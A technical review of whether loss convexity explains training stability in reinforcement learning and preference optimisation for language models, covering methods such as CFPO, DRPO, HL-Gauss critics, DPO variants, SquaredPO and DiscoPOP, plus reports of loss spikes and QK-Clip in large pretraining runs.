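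Çağatan and colleagues call the penalty convex. It is convex in ρ, but so is PPO's clipped loss, and neither loss is convex in the logits. The new loss is bounded as a function of the logits because ρ can only lie between 0 and 1/π_old(a). Convexity in these variables therefore cannot explain any difference between the two methods.

CFPO made training more stable. Çağatan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights on 7,500 mathematics problems, reusing each batch up to 16 times. Starting from the base models, GRPO collapsed at 8 uses per batch with the two smaller models and at 16 with the largest. CFPO broke down only at 16 uses with the 1.5- and 7-billion models, and never with the 3-billion model. Each setting had a single run.

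The two methods had similar accuracy on MATH500. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, CFPO did worse with the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models. Çağatan and colleagues found that these models more often left answers incomplete or wrote in the wrong language when trained with CFPO, and they interpret the gap as weaker instruction-following.

They also trained Llama-3-8B with a learned reward model and compared CFPO with RLOO, which measures each response against the others for the same prompt:

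| Measure | Before | RLOO | CFPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | 3.5 | 18.2 | 17.1 |
| The same, controlled for length (%) | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.3 |
| Exact instruction-following, IFEval (%) | 59.6 | 47.0 | 55.6 |
| Average of six general tests | 0.603 | 0.531 | 0.577 |

RLOO's responses grew longer during training and CFPO's did not, which explains why controlling for length favours CFPO.

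A tighter limit on policy change could account for all of these results. CFPO's penalty slows updates even inside the usual clip range, and reward rose more slowly with CFPO than with GRPO or RLOO. Çağatan and colleagues kept all other settings the same, so their experiments do not rule out that a lower learning rate or a narrower clip would have stabilised GRPO equally well. The penalty has no effect when each batch is used for only one step, because its gradient is zero at ρ = 1. CFPO and GRPO are identical in that setting, so the collapse that Zhang and colleagues observed would have affected both.

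### Smooth trust regions and bounded gradients

A trust region is the set of policies close enough to the old one for the surrogate to be reliable. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) interprets PPO's clip as a limit on a noisy estimate of the distance between the new and old policies, based on a single sampled token. The ratio of a token's new probability to its old one is a poor measure of that distance. If a token's probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, the ratio is 100 although hardly any probability has moved. If it falls from 0.99 to 0.80, 19% of the probability has moved, but the ratio is 0.81, which is inside PPO's usual clip range.

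An alternative is to limit the change in probability, |π − π_old|. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, do this smoothly by multiplying SPO's penalty by the token's old probability:

−ρA + (|A|/(2δ)) π_old(a)(ρ − 1)²

This loss, called DRPO, is a convex quadratic in ρ, like SPO's, but the two behave very differently for rare tokens. If the advantage is positive, ε and δ are both 1, and a token's probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, SPO multiplies the ordinary policy gradient by −98, while DRPO multiplies it by 0.999.

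A single sample can still produce a large gradient under DRPO, because the ordinary policy gradient itself contains a factor of ρ. Averaged over samples, the token's low chance of being sampled cancels that factor, so DRPO's expected gradient with respect to the logits is bounded, unlike SPO's. Yao and colleagues report that DRPO makes training more stable and efficient across model sizes, architectures and numerical precisions. In their ablations, standard KL and total-variation penalties sometimes did worse, which they attribute to gradients that again depend on the ratio. Both penalties are convex in the probabilities, so the size and direction of the gradients seem to matter more than convexity.

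Other methods smooth the clip without adding a penalty. For example, *Smooth Gate Functions for Soft Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on SAPO, which gradually reduces the weight of samples as their ratios grow.

### Regression to a target

Regression methods, like LCO, train the policy towards a definite target, whereas PPO's loss pushes a probability up or down until the clip stops it. For a sampled response y, A*-PO and OAPL minimise

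(β log(π(y|x)/π_old(y|x)) − A)²

so with β = 1 and A = 0.5, the target is to multiply the response's probability by e^0.5, or about 1.65.

*Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) shows that, apart from a constant and a positive factor, this squared error equals

−A log π(y|x) + (β/2)(log(π(y|x)/π_old(y|x)))²

The first term is the ordinary weighted log-likelihood and the second penalises movement away from the old policy. For this loss, a fixed target and a limit on policy change are therefore the same thing, and no experiment could separate their effects.

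The squared error is not always convex in the logits, even when the response is a single token. The log-ratio is concave in the logits, so the loss is convex where the log-ratio is below its target but can curve downwards where it is above. Training starts with a log-ratio of zero, so responses with negative advantages start above their targets. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* attributes PPO's large gradients to these same samples.

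An earlier method, REBEL, compares two responses to the same prompt and regresses the difference in their log-ratios on the difference in their rewards. As with IPO, the loss is convex in the logits when both responses are single tokens, but generally not when they are longer.

*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) introduces A\*-PO, whose theory requires only realizability, meaning that the network can represent the optimal policy. The paper compares this with the theory for PPO and REBEL, which often requires policy completeness, a stronger condition meaning roughly that the network can represent every intermediate update. The proof that stochastic gradient descent can optimise A\*-PO's loss covers log-linear policies, whose logits are linear in the weights, so it does not address the curvature that comes from the network itself.

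*Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also fits the policy to a target. It derives the best policy under a limit on the ratio and then minimises an advantage-weighted divergence from that policy. On simulated robots, Atari games and language-model fine-tuning, it generally matched or outperformed PPO and GRPO in stability and final performance. Using a target is not always enough to outperform PPO, since LCO-MSE also uses one and did no better on Qwen-3-4B.

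The remaining explanation is less noise. LCO's default version uses every token in the vocabulary, which removes the randomness of learning from one sampled token at a time. Less noise cannot be the whole explanation, because LCO kept a lead when it used only sampled tokens.

### A non-convex objective that learned faster

Deshmukh and colleagues compared PPO with Convex-Concave Reinforcement Learning (CCRL), tuning each method separately and giving each the same amount of experience. CCRL's objective covers k consecutive decisions. It is linear in the probabilities when k = 1 and non-convex when k is 2 or more.

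The first task has two decisions. The best first action brings an immediate penalty and is rewarded only if the second action is also right. Under a uniform policy its advantage is −7, so one-step methods begin by making it less likely. Over 100 seeds, CCRL with k = 2 reached 90% of the best possible return after 1.4 policy updates on average. PPO needed 3.3, TRPO (which limits the KL divergence explicitly) 3.1, and AWR (which fits the policy by weighted maximum likelihood) 2.1. All four eventually came close to the optimum.

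Longer chains of decisions widened the gap with PPO. The table shows the number of updates needed to reach 90% of the best return, averaged over 300 seeds.

| Decisions in the chain | PPO | CCRL, k = 1 | CCRL, k = full length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.9 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 9.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Deshmukh and colleagues emphasise the benefit of covering more decisions. Yet with four or six decisions, CCRL was already much faster than PPO at k = 1, so most of the gain in those cases must come from other parts of the algorithm. The non-convex objective gave a large benefit only on the chain of five.

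On four standard control tasks, CCRL with k = 1 matched PPO on two and did modestly worse on the other two. Increasing k brought no consistent improvement and clearly hurt performance on CartPole and LunarLander. These tasks give frequent rewards, so looking several decisions ahead adds more noise but little information.

The last comparison used a simplified simulation of sepsis treatment, in which doses have no immediate benefit but make later treatment effective. PPO and CCRL with k = 2 both ended with a survival rate of about 82%, close to the best possible 84%. Averaged over all of training, survival was 81.5% with CCRL and 73.2% with PPO, because CCRL learned much faster.

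Noise seems to be the main reason CCRL failed on this task. The algorithm multiplies k probability ratios and limits the logarithm of each one. With k = 3 and a limit of 5, the product can reach e^15, or about 3.3 million, and final survival was 11%. Lowering the limit to 2 reduced the largest possible product to about 400 and raised survival to 60%, even though the objective was still non-convex. All these tasks are far smaller than language-model training, and each round of CCRL requires solving a convex optimisation problem, which would take a lot of computation at that scale.

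### Squared error and cross-entropy for value functions

Many reinforcement learning algorithms also train a value network, or critic, to predict future reward. The loss is usually the squared error between the prediction and a target, and it is strongly convex in the prediction. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) replaced squared error with cross-entropy, which is convex in the logits but not strongly convex. If the degree of convexity determined how well networks train, squared error should work better.

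To use cross-entropy, they divided the range of possible values into bins. The network outputs one logit per bin, softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the predicted value is the average of the bin centres weighted by those probabilities. There are several ways to turn a numerical target into probabilities:

- One-hot puts all the probability on the nearest bin.
- Two-hot divides it between the two nearest bins so that their average equals the target. With bins at 0.2 and 0.3, a target of 0.23 gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.
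- HL-Gauss spreads it over about six bins in the shape of a bell curve.

HL-Gauss clearly beat squared error on 60 Atari games. The difference mattered especially for large networks. When a single network learned 63 versions of the game Asteroids, increasing its size beyond a certain point made performance much worse with squared error but slightly better with HL-Gauss. Replacing squared error with HL-Gauss also raised the performance of a 60-million-weight robot-control transformer by 67% and that of a 125-million-weight transformer playing the word game Wordle by 40%.

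Farebrother and colleagues then tested whether the new output format was responsible for the gains from HL-Gauss. They kept the bins and the softmax but trained the predicted value with squared error. Because the prediction cannot leave the range of the bins, this loss is bounded and therefore not convex in the logits. It performed no better than ordinary squared error. HL-Gauss, which has the same outputs but a convex loss, performed better than this version, and the comparison is one of the closest existing tests of convexity in the logits.

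Two-hot cross-entropy is as convex as HL-Gauss cross-entropy, but it did worse than ordinary squared error when learning from live play. The curvature of cross-entropy does not depend on the target, so the difference between two-hot and HL-Gauss must come from their targets. Bounded gradients do not explain the results either, because squared error with softmax also has them.

Farebrother and colleagues found better support for two other explanations. The first is that a value network's targets change as the policy improves. When they estimated the value of a fixed policy instead, most of HL-Gauss's advantage disappeared. The second is that targets are noisy. As they added random noise to the rewards, performance fell more slowly with HL-Gauss than with squared error. They also write that the two losses performed about equally in Atari games without random effects, but they state the opposite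 in the caption of the corresponding figure.

In *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues (2025) found that cross-entropy losses can outperform squared error even in linear reinforcement learning. Both losses are convex in the weights when outputs are linear in the weights and the targets are fixed, so convexity cannot explain the difference. Their explanation is that the mean absolute error of the predictions gives better control over the quality of the resulting policy than the mean squared error, and that cross-entropy is better aligned with mean absolute error.

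Cross-entropy critics have since been widely adopted, according to *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which names two recent algorithms that use them, SimbaV2 and BRC. These critics require a range of values chosen in advance. *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that targets outside this range cause an error that earlier work could ignore only by making the range wide enough.

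*Start Classifying* (2026) applies the idea to PPO for language models. It trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems and changes only the critic, not the policy's loss. The table gives averages over five sets of competition problems, with 256 attempts per problem.

| Critic loss | Average accuracy (%) | Problems solved at least once (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 15.88 | 38.48 |
| Cross-entropy, success or failure | 15.50 | 45.67 |
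| Cross-entropy, one-hot | 14.86 | 43.55 |
| Cross-entropy, two-hot | 17.55 | 45.00 |
| Cross-entropy, HL-Gauss | 18.74 | 48.06 |

All five losses are convex in the critic's outputs, but average accuracy differed by almost four points between the best and worst, and two of the cross-entropy losses gave lower average accuracy than squared error. HL-Gauss's lead over squared error ranged from 0.9 points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, to 5.2 on AIME 2025.

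The critic affects the policy through the advantage, which in this experiment was the final reward (0 or 1) minus the critic's prediction. On AIME 2024, the squared-error critic was too optimistic about attempts that were likely to fail. The average advantage was −0.60 for wrong answers and only +0.23 for correct ones, so training penalised failures much more strongly than it rewarded successes. With HL-Gauss, the averages were close to −0.46 and +0.46. HL-Gauss also reduced the Brier score, the mean squared error of predicted probabilities, by 19%. The better critic improved PPO without making the policy's loss more convex.

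### An experiment that would isolate convexity

Researchers could test the effect of convexity more cleanly by switching between the two KL divergences between a policy π and LCO's target π*, while keeping the target, data, network and optimiser the same. LCO-KLD minimises KL(π*‖π), which is convex in the logits. The reverse divergence, KL(π‖π*), is the usual KL-penalised objective in another form and is not convex in the logits. Both divergences are zero only at π = π*, where they also have the same curvature.

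With two actions, let p be the probability of the first action, z the difference between the logits, and p* and z* their target values. The derivatives with respect to z are

- p − p* for KL(π*‖π)
- p(1−p)(z − z*) for KL(π‖π*)

If p starts at 0.5 and the target is 0.27, the derivatives of the convex and non-convex losses are 0.23 and 0.25, so training would be almost identical with either loss. If p starts at 0.99 and the target is 0.01, the convex loss's derivative falls from 0.98 to 0.49 by the time p reaches 0.5, while the non-convex loss's derivative rises from 0.09 to 1.15, much as PPO's gradients do. The experiment would therefore need some runs with advantages that are large relative to β, because convexity could hardly make a difference when they are small.

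The experiments would also need to control for other explanations. The two losses have gradients of different sizes, so each would need its own tuned learning rate, and some runs should rescale all gradients to the same length. One loss may also limit policy change more tightly than the other. To control for this, researchers could stop each inner loop once the policy reaches a set KL divergence from the old one.

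The network must also be able to match π*, or the two divergences will favour different policies. A preliminary test could ensure this by taking the target from another checkpoint of the same network. The main test would need several seeds and well over 6,000 steps. If the non-convex loss still collapsed more often under these conditions, its lack of convexity in the logits would be the most likely reason.

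## Experiments that change the loss in preference training

Preference training allows a cleaner test of the loss than reinforcement learning does because the data stay fixed. DPO, IPO and SLiC differ mainly in the function f that they apply to the preference margin, so researchers can change f and nothing else. Comparing these three convex functions shows how much the shape of a convex loss matters, and comparing them with non-convex functions shows whether convexity matters.

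### How f controls regularisation

While margins are small, the curvature of f at zero, relative to its slope, determines how strongly training keeps the policy near the reference. Tang and colleagues argue that as margins grow, this strength depends instead on the tail of f, its shape at large margins. This regularisation acts only on responses in the dataset, whereas the KL penalty in DPO's derivation acts on the policy's own responses, so a policy can stay close to the reference on the dataset and drift from it elsewhere. In summarisation runs, drift on the dataset and drift on the policy's own responses tracked each other closely when β was large but much less closely when β was small.

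Tang and colleagues compared the losses by training summarisation models at a range of β values and two learning rates. They used a preference model with 11 billion weights as the gold judge. For every loss, the win rate first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The peaks were about equally high and came at similar KL divergences. The losses differed mainly in their best β, which was about 1 for the squared loss and about 10 for most of the others.

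The loss's tail seems to matter more than its curvature at zero. The ratio |f″(0)/f′(0)| is 1 for both the squared loss and the exponential loss e^(−m), yet at large β the policy drifted about as far with the exponential loss as with the logistic loss, whose ratio is ½.

The comparison also included the non-convex Savage loss, which is concave for margins below about −0.7. It behaved much like the logistic loss. But training starts at a margin of zero, where the Savage loss is convex, so many pairs may never have reached the concave part.

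### Comparisons with and without tuning

Because the best β depends on the loss, comparing losses at a single β can favour the one that suits that value. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each of eight methods. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) instead ran 20 variants of DPO at their published default settings. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (Lu, Chan and colleagues, 2024) used DPO's settings for every loss in its main task.

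| Study | Model and test | DPO | IPO | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, summaries, win rate (%) | 91.2 | 91.4 | – |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, ArenaHard, win rate (%) | 19.0 | 19.1 | – |
| Li | Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K, accuracy (%) | 49.8 ± 2.3 | 52.4 ± 0.8 | 49.9 ± 2.4 |
| Li | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K, accuracy (%) | 83.9 | 81.4 | – |
| Lu and colleagues | Gemma-7B, MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 7.89 | – | 7.88 |
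| Lu and colleagues | Gemma-7B, summaries, win rate (%) | 88.3 ± 1.1 | – | 83.0 ± 1.3 |

When tuned, DPO and IPO performed almost identically. The hinge loss did clearly worse than DPO only on summarisation. Tang and colleagues, who varied β, found no such gap in their summarisation experiments.

Li reports that none of the variants significantly outperformed DPO after a correction for multiple comparisons. Only SimPO, which drops the reference policy, differed significantly, scoring 11.5 points lower than DPO on the 1.5-billion-weight model. But accuracy varied by about two points between runs, so the test could easily miss a gap of two or three points. Li also found that a software bug had fed the data in the same order for every seed, and 12 of the 20 variants ended with identical losses in all five runs.

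Li then repeated the main comparison on that model with three working seeds. IPO clearly beat DPO, scoring 52.2 ± 0.2% against 49.1 ± 0.6%, but DPO scored higher with 7 billion parameters.

Using the same β does not make these runs equivalent. With β = 0.1, Li's version of IPO has a target log-ratio gap of 5, and its first gradient with respect to that gap is 200 times as large as DPO's (10 against 0.05). AdamW cancels much of a constant difference in scale, but plain gradient descent would not. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) points out that even within DPO, lowering β both weakens the regularisation and shrinks the gradient, which has much the same effect as lowering the learning rate.

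Gorbatovski and colleagues found a larger difference between pairwise and pointwise losses. Pairwise losses, such as DPO's and IPO's, depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Pointwise losses separately raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's. With Llama-3.1-8B, all four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones on every measure, which would happen by chance one time in 70. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the results were mixed.

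Convexity does not explain this pattern. The pointwise method APO-Zero minimises −σ(βr_chosen) + σ(βr_rejected), where r is a response's log-ratio. This loss is bounded and therefore not convex in the log-ratios. APO-Zero reached 17.3% on ArenaHard, while the other three pointwise methods, whose losses are convex in their scores, reached between 13.5% and 15.2%.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity on raising or lowering the scores of both responses together. Pairwise losses depend only on the difference between the two scores, which may help the model rank responses but also allows both responses to become less likely.

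### Why the preferred answer can become less likely

Suppose β = 1 and training halves the chosen response's probability while cutting the rejected response's to a twentieth of its initial value. The margin is ln 0.5 − ln 0.05 = ln 10, or about 2.3, and DPO's loss falls from 0.69 to 0.10. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement, where the loss improves but the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls.

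The chosen response's log-probability could not fall if each response were a single token and every token had its own free logit. A small gradient step would then add δ to the chosen token's logit and subtract δ from the rejected token's logit. This would change the chosen token's log-probability by δ(1 − π_chosen + π_rejected), which is always positive.

In a language model, however, each logit is the dot product of a hidden vector h, shared by all tokens, and a vector specific to that token. Changing h to favour one token over another therefore also changes the logits of all the other tokens. For example, suppose a model has a single trainable number h and three tokens, "Yes", "No" and "Never", whose vectors are the numbers 1, −1 and −2. In the training pair, "No" is the preferred response and "Never" is the rejected one. The logit gap between them is −h − (−2h) = h, so with β = 1 and a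 reference at h = 0, the DPO loss is log(1 + e^(−h)).

| h | Loss | "Yes" | "No" (preferred) | "Never" (rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |

The loss is convex in h, the only weight, and falls throughout training. But the preferred token becomes less likely from the first step, because raising h favors "Yes" over every other token.

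Razin and colleagues observed the same effect in real models. They trained each model on one prompt with single-token responses, a case in which DPO's loss is convex in the logits. The preferred token's probability dropped at some point in training by an average of 0.21 to 0.96 over ten prompts, depending on the model and the pair of tokens. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became more likely. In other cases, the probability shifted to harmless variants of the preferred token, such as the same word with a space in front. Training with IPO gave similar results.

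With longer responses, displacement was worst when the model represented the two responses similarly. Razin and colleagues measure this similarity with the score H₊·H₋ − ‖H₊‖², where H₊ and H₋ are the sums of the hidden vectors over the preferred and rejected responses. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals for unsafe prompts, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing high-scoring pairs largely prevented this, and worked better than adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses.

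Reducing a rejected token's probability can also reduce the probability of other tokens directly, through the softmax. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a gradient step of size η on the logits reduces the log-probability of the third. The step raises the first two logits in proportion to their probabilities, by 0.7η and 0.2η, and lowers the third by 0.9η. After normalisation, the log-probabilities change by about +0.26η, −0.24η and −1.34η, so the second token becomes less likely even though the step targets only the third.

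*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) studies it in a simple softmax classifier by treating the rejected response as an example with a negative learning rate, so that training increases a convex loss instead of reducing it. In DPO, the upward push on the chosen token offsets the effect where the two responses first differ. Nothing offsets it for the rejected response's later tokens, and the shared weights can spread the effect to other contexts.

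Some researchers have argued that displacement is inevitable, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026). Averaged over responses from the reference policy, the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) equals −KL(π_ref‖π), which is never positive. But that average includes both chosen and rejected responses. If a chosen and a rejected response each start at probability 0.5 and end at 0.8 and 0.2, respectively, the average log-ratio is −0.22, even though the chosen response has become more likely.

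### SquaredPO and non-convex divergences

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, try to limit displacement by changing the penalty from which DPO is derived. They replace the KL divergence with

D_f(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y) f(t(y))

where t = π/π_ref and f(1) = 0. This f is a function of the probability ratio, not of the preference margin, and f(t) = t log t gives the KL divergence. At the optimum, the reward equals βf′(t) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, so DPO's loss becomes

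−log σ(βf′(t_chosen) − βf′(t_rejected))

Earlier derivations assumed that f was convex, but Pipano and colleagues prove that this is unnecessary. They show that, for smooth f whose slope has a limit at zero, the derivation works exactly when f′(t) tends to −∞ as t approaches zero. This condition ensures that the best policy gives every response a nonzero probability.

The outer function −log σ is convex in the margin even if f is not convex, but a convex f does not make the loss convex in the log-ratios. For example, an earlier method, χPO, uses the convex function f(t) = ½(t−1)² + t log t, but its loss is locally concave in the chosen response's log-ratio when β = 1, t_chosen = 1 and t_rejected = 10.

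Pipano and colleagues' own method, SquaredPO, uses f(t) = ½(log t)², which is non-convex because it curves downwards for t above e. Its slope is f′(t) = (log t)/t, whereas DPO's is log t plus a constant. If the chosen response's probability falls to a tenth of its reference value, the margin drops by 2.3β under DPO and by 23β under SquaredPO, so SquaredPO penalises such falls much more strongly. Above t = e, (log t)/t declines, so making the chosen response even more likely increases the loss. SquaredPO's loss is therefore non-convex in the log-ratios too.

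The theory of displacement uses the fact that the same loss can also be derived from an objective that penalises only responses in the dataset. If f has its unique minimum at c ≤ 1 and some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those inside, every optimal policy for this objective gives each dataset response at most c times its reference probability. This is because moving the excess probability outside the dataset lowers the penalty without reducing the reward. For f(t) = t log t, c is 1/e, about 0.37. Pipano and colleagues therefore require the minimum to be at t = 1 or above, as it is for SquaredPO. They prove that this condition is necessary but not that it is sufficient.

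Whether a loss meets the condition depends on how one writes f. Adding a multiple of t − 1 to f moves its minimum without changing the divergence or the preference loss. Writing the KL divergence with t log t − t + 1 puts the minimum at 1, so DPO also meets the condition. Adding 1.39(t − 1) to SquaredPO's function moves its minimum to about 0.5, so SquaredPO fails it. The condition therefore cannot explain why the two losses behave differently, but the steeper slope at small t can.

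In experiments, SquaredPO did reduce displacement. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and measured win rates (%) against the original model.

| Epochs | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 ± 1.0 | 51.2 ± 0.8 | 50.8 ± 0.7 |
| 2 | 45.0 ± 1.1 | 48.9 ± 1.1 | 50.6 ± 1.1 |
| 4 | 34.7 ± 1.3 | 48.3 ± 1.1 | 51.0 ± 0.7 |

Among the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% kept becoming less likely in each of the next three epochs with DPO, compared with 4.21% with SquaredPO. After one epoch, the two methods scored almost the same on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench.

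These results show that a non-convex f can work well, but not that it is better than a convex one. SquaredPO's win rate stayed close to 50%, so it avoided DPO's decline without improving much on the original model. Tang and colleagues had already found that DPO drifts far from the reference and gets worse at β = 0.01, the value used in these runs. A larger β might also have prevented DPO's decline.

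### An automated search for losses

SquaredPO still applies a convex function to its margin. Lu and colleagues searched for replacements for that function by asking GPT-4 to write new losses as code. They trained a model with each loss, reported its MT-Bench score to GPT-4 and asked for another. After about 100 losses, they tested the best ones on other tasks and selected DiscoPOP:

f(m) = (1 − σ(m/τ)) log(1 + e^(−m)) + σ(m/τ) e^(−m)

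With τ = 0.05, this switches rapidly from the logistic loss to the exponential loss as the margin m passes zero. The exponential loss is higher there (1 against 0.69), so f rises from about 0.79 at m = −0.12 to 0.88 at m = 0.07 before falling towards zero. Training starts at a margin of zero, where the slope has the wrong sign, so gradient descent with small steps on a single pair would move to m = −0.12 and stop, slightly favouring the rejected response. In real training, large steps and other pairs can carry a margin past the maximum at m = 0.07.

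DiscoPOP nevertheless did well, with a win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2 of 13.2 ± 1.0%, compared with 11.2 ± 1.0% for DPO. CELL, another discovered loss, mixes the same logistic and exponential losses as DiscoPOP but in fixed equal shares, which makes it convex. It scored 10.3 ± 0.9%. DiscoPOP's advantage over DPO is less certain, since a publicly released DPO model matched it on length-controlled win rate (14.7% against 14.8%). On summaries, DPO was slightly ahead.

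The non-convexity probably hurt training at other values of β. When Lu and colleagues used DiscoPOP with β = 0.01 to train a model to write positive film reviews, the model got stuck producing mostly negative ones. They attribute this to the local minimum at negative margins. Their explanation fits the formula, since crossing from the minimum to the top of the hump takes a change of about 19 in the log-ratio gap at β = 0.01, compared with about 4 at β = 0.05, the value used in the search. At β = 2.5 and above, the loss spiked and training collapsed, possibly because of large gradients in the non-convex part.

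### Mislabelled pairs

Non-convex losses have a clearer theoretical advantage when some labels are wrong. Suppose a model correctly prefers one answer by a margin of 5, but the annotator marked the other answer as better. The margin in the logistic loss is then −5, and the gradient has size 0.993. A correctly labelled pair with a margin of 5 has a gradient of only 0.0067, so one wrong label contributes as large a gradient as about 148 right ones. The penalty also has no upper limit, because any convex loss that decreases at zero grows at least linearly as the margin becomes more negative. The squared and exponential losses grow even faster.

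The sigmoid loss σ(−m) is bounded, and its gradient is about 0.0066 at both 5 and −5. It is also symmetric, meaning that f(m) + f(−m) is a constant C. If a fraction ε of labels is flipped at random, the average loss is

(1−ε)f(m) + εf(−m) = (1−2ε)f(m) + εC

For ε below one half, this has the same minimiser as the loss on clean labels, even if the model cannot fit every pair. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) uses such losses to train reward models and proves a policy improvement guarantee. However, a model trained with a bounded loss also learns slowly from correctly labelled pairs that it gets badly wrong.

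A convex loss can be symmetric only if it is a straight line, because any upward curvature at m would require equal downward curvature at −m. The line f(m) = −m has no minimum, so training would increase the margin forever at a constant rate.

Robust DPO corrects for noise while keeping a convex loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its formula for a known flip rate ε, where L is DPO's loss:

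((1−ε)L(m) − εL(−m))/(1−2ε)

Since L(−m) = L(m) + m, this loss equals L(m) − εm/(1−2ε), which is DPO's loss minus a linear term, so it has the same curvature. Its average over the random label flips is exactly the clean loss. But on any single pair, it falls without limit as the margin grows. With ε = 0.1, the size of its gradient levels off at 0.125 for large margins instead of going to zero, so a model that can fit each label separately increases its margins even faster than with DPO.

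The correction also assumes that every pair is equally likely to have a flipped label. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss for flip rates that differ between pairs, and *SquareχPO* (2025) proves error bounds for a least-squares method with corrupted labels.

Li's comparison includes two DPO variants designed for robustness, RobustDPO and the more conservative CDPO. They scored 50.9 ± 2.1% and 50.7 ± 1.9%, against 49.8 ± 2.3% for DPO. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at mathematics problems, not from human annotators, so these scores are weak evidence of how the methods would perform on data with human labelling errors.

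## Reports of instability from large training runs

The largest training runs cost too much to repeat with a different loss, so most of the evidence from them comes from developers' reports of single runs. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text by minimising cross-entropy, which is convex in the logits. In the reinforcement learning that follows, developers mostly use clipped or weighted objectives that are not convex in the logits. Both stages have had long stable runs and sudden failures.

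### Loss spikes under cross-entropy

Most of these models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes such a model with 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active per token. The model was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) shows one isolated spike during pretraining, while *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes recurring spikes in models with up to 1.6 trillion weights. The main loss in all three cases was cross-entropy, which is convex in the model's outputs. This convexity therefore does not guarantee a stable run, and it cannot explain why some runs were smoother than others.

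*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on a model with about 300 billion weights, separates narrow loss spikes, which last a few steps and hardly matter, from wide ones, which can push benchmark scores close to random guessing. It attributes both to particular combinations of data and optimiser state. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its square, and β₁ and β₂ set how slowly these two averages change. Suppose a weight's gradient has been 1 for a long time and jumps to 10. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the next update is 1.8 times the usual size, because the second average has barely changed. With β₂ = 0.95, the setting in DeepSeek-V4, it is only 0.8 times.

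When a spike appeared, the team skipped the update, returned the data to later batches and reduced the learning rate if the spike persisted. Skipping updates may not prevent later spikes. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) used high learning rates to cause spikes in small models and found that skipping the triggering batches and restoring the earlier optimiser state only postponed the next spike. DeepSeek found the same when it returned to earlier checkpoints.

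### Growing attention scores

One common cause of spikes is growth in the scores that attention layers compute. Each token's vector x yields a query xW_q and a key xW_k, where W_q and W_k are weight matrices. The score between two tokens is the dot product of one's query with the other's key, divided by a constant, and a softmax over the scores determines how much each token draws on the others. Doubling both matrices quadruples every score. The convexity of cross-entropy does not limit this growth, because the scores are part of the map from weights to logits, not the loss.

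The Kimi team first trained a model with 53 billion weights using the Muon optimiser, and its largest attention scores soon passed 1,000. *Kimi K2* notes that scores of this size usually bring loss spikes and occasionally divergence. It tentatively attributes the high scores to Muon's updates, whose equal singular values make them more likely to reinforce directions in which the weight matrix is already large.

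The team's remedy, QK-Clip, acts on the weights after each optimiser step. If the largest score S in an attention head exceeds 100, the basic version multiplies both W_q and W_k by √(100/S). A head whose largest score is 400 has both matrices halved, which brings that score back to 100. In the full run, 12.7% of heads needed clipping at least once during the first 70,000 steps, and none did afterwards. In a separate test of a model with 3 billion weights, a stricter threshold of 30 left the loss curve almost unchanged. The full run's loss curve was smooth, but the team did not train the full model without QK-Clip, so it is unknown how badly the run would have gone otherwise.

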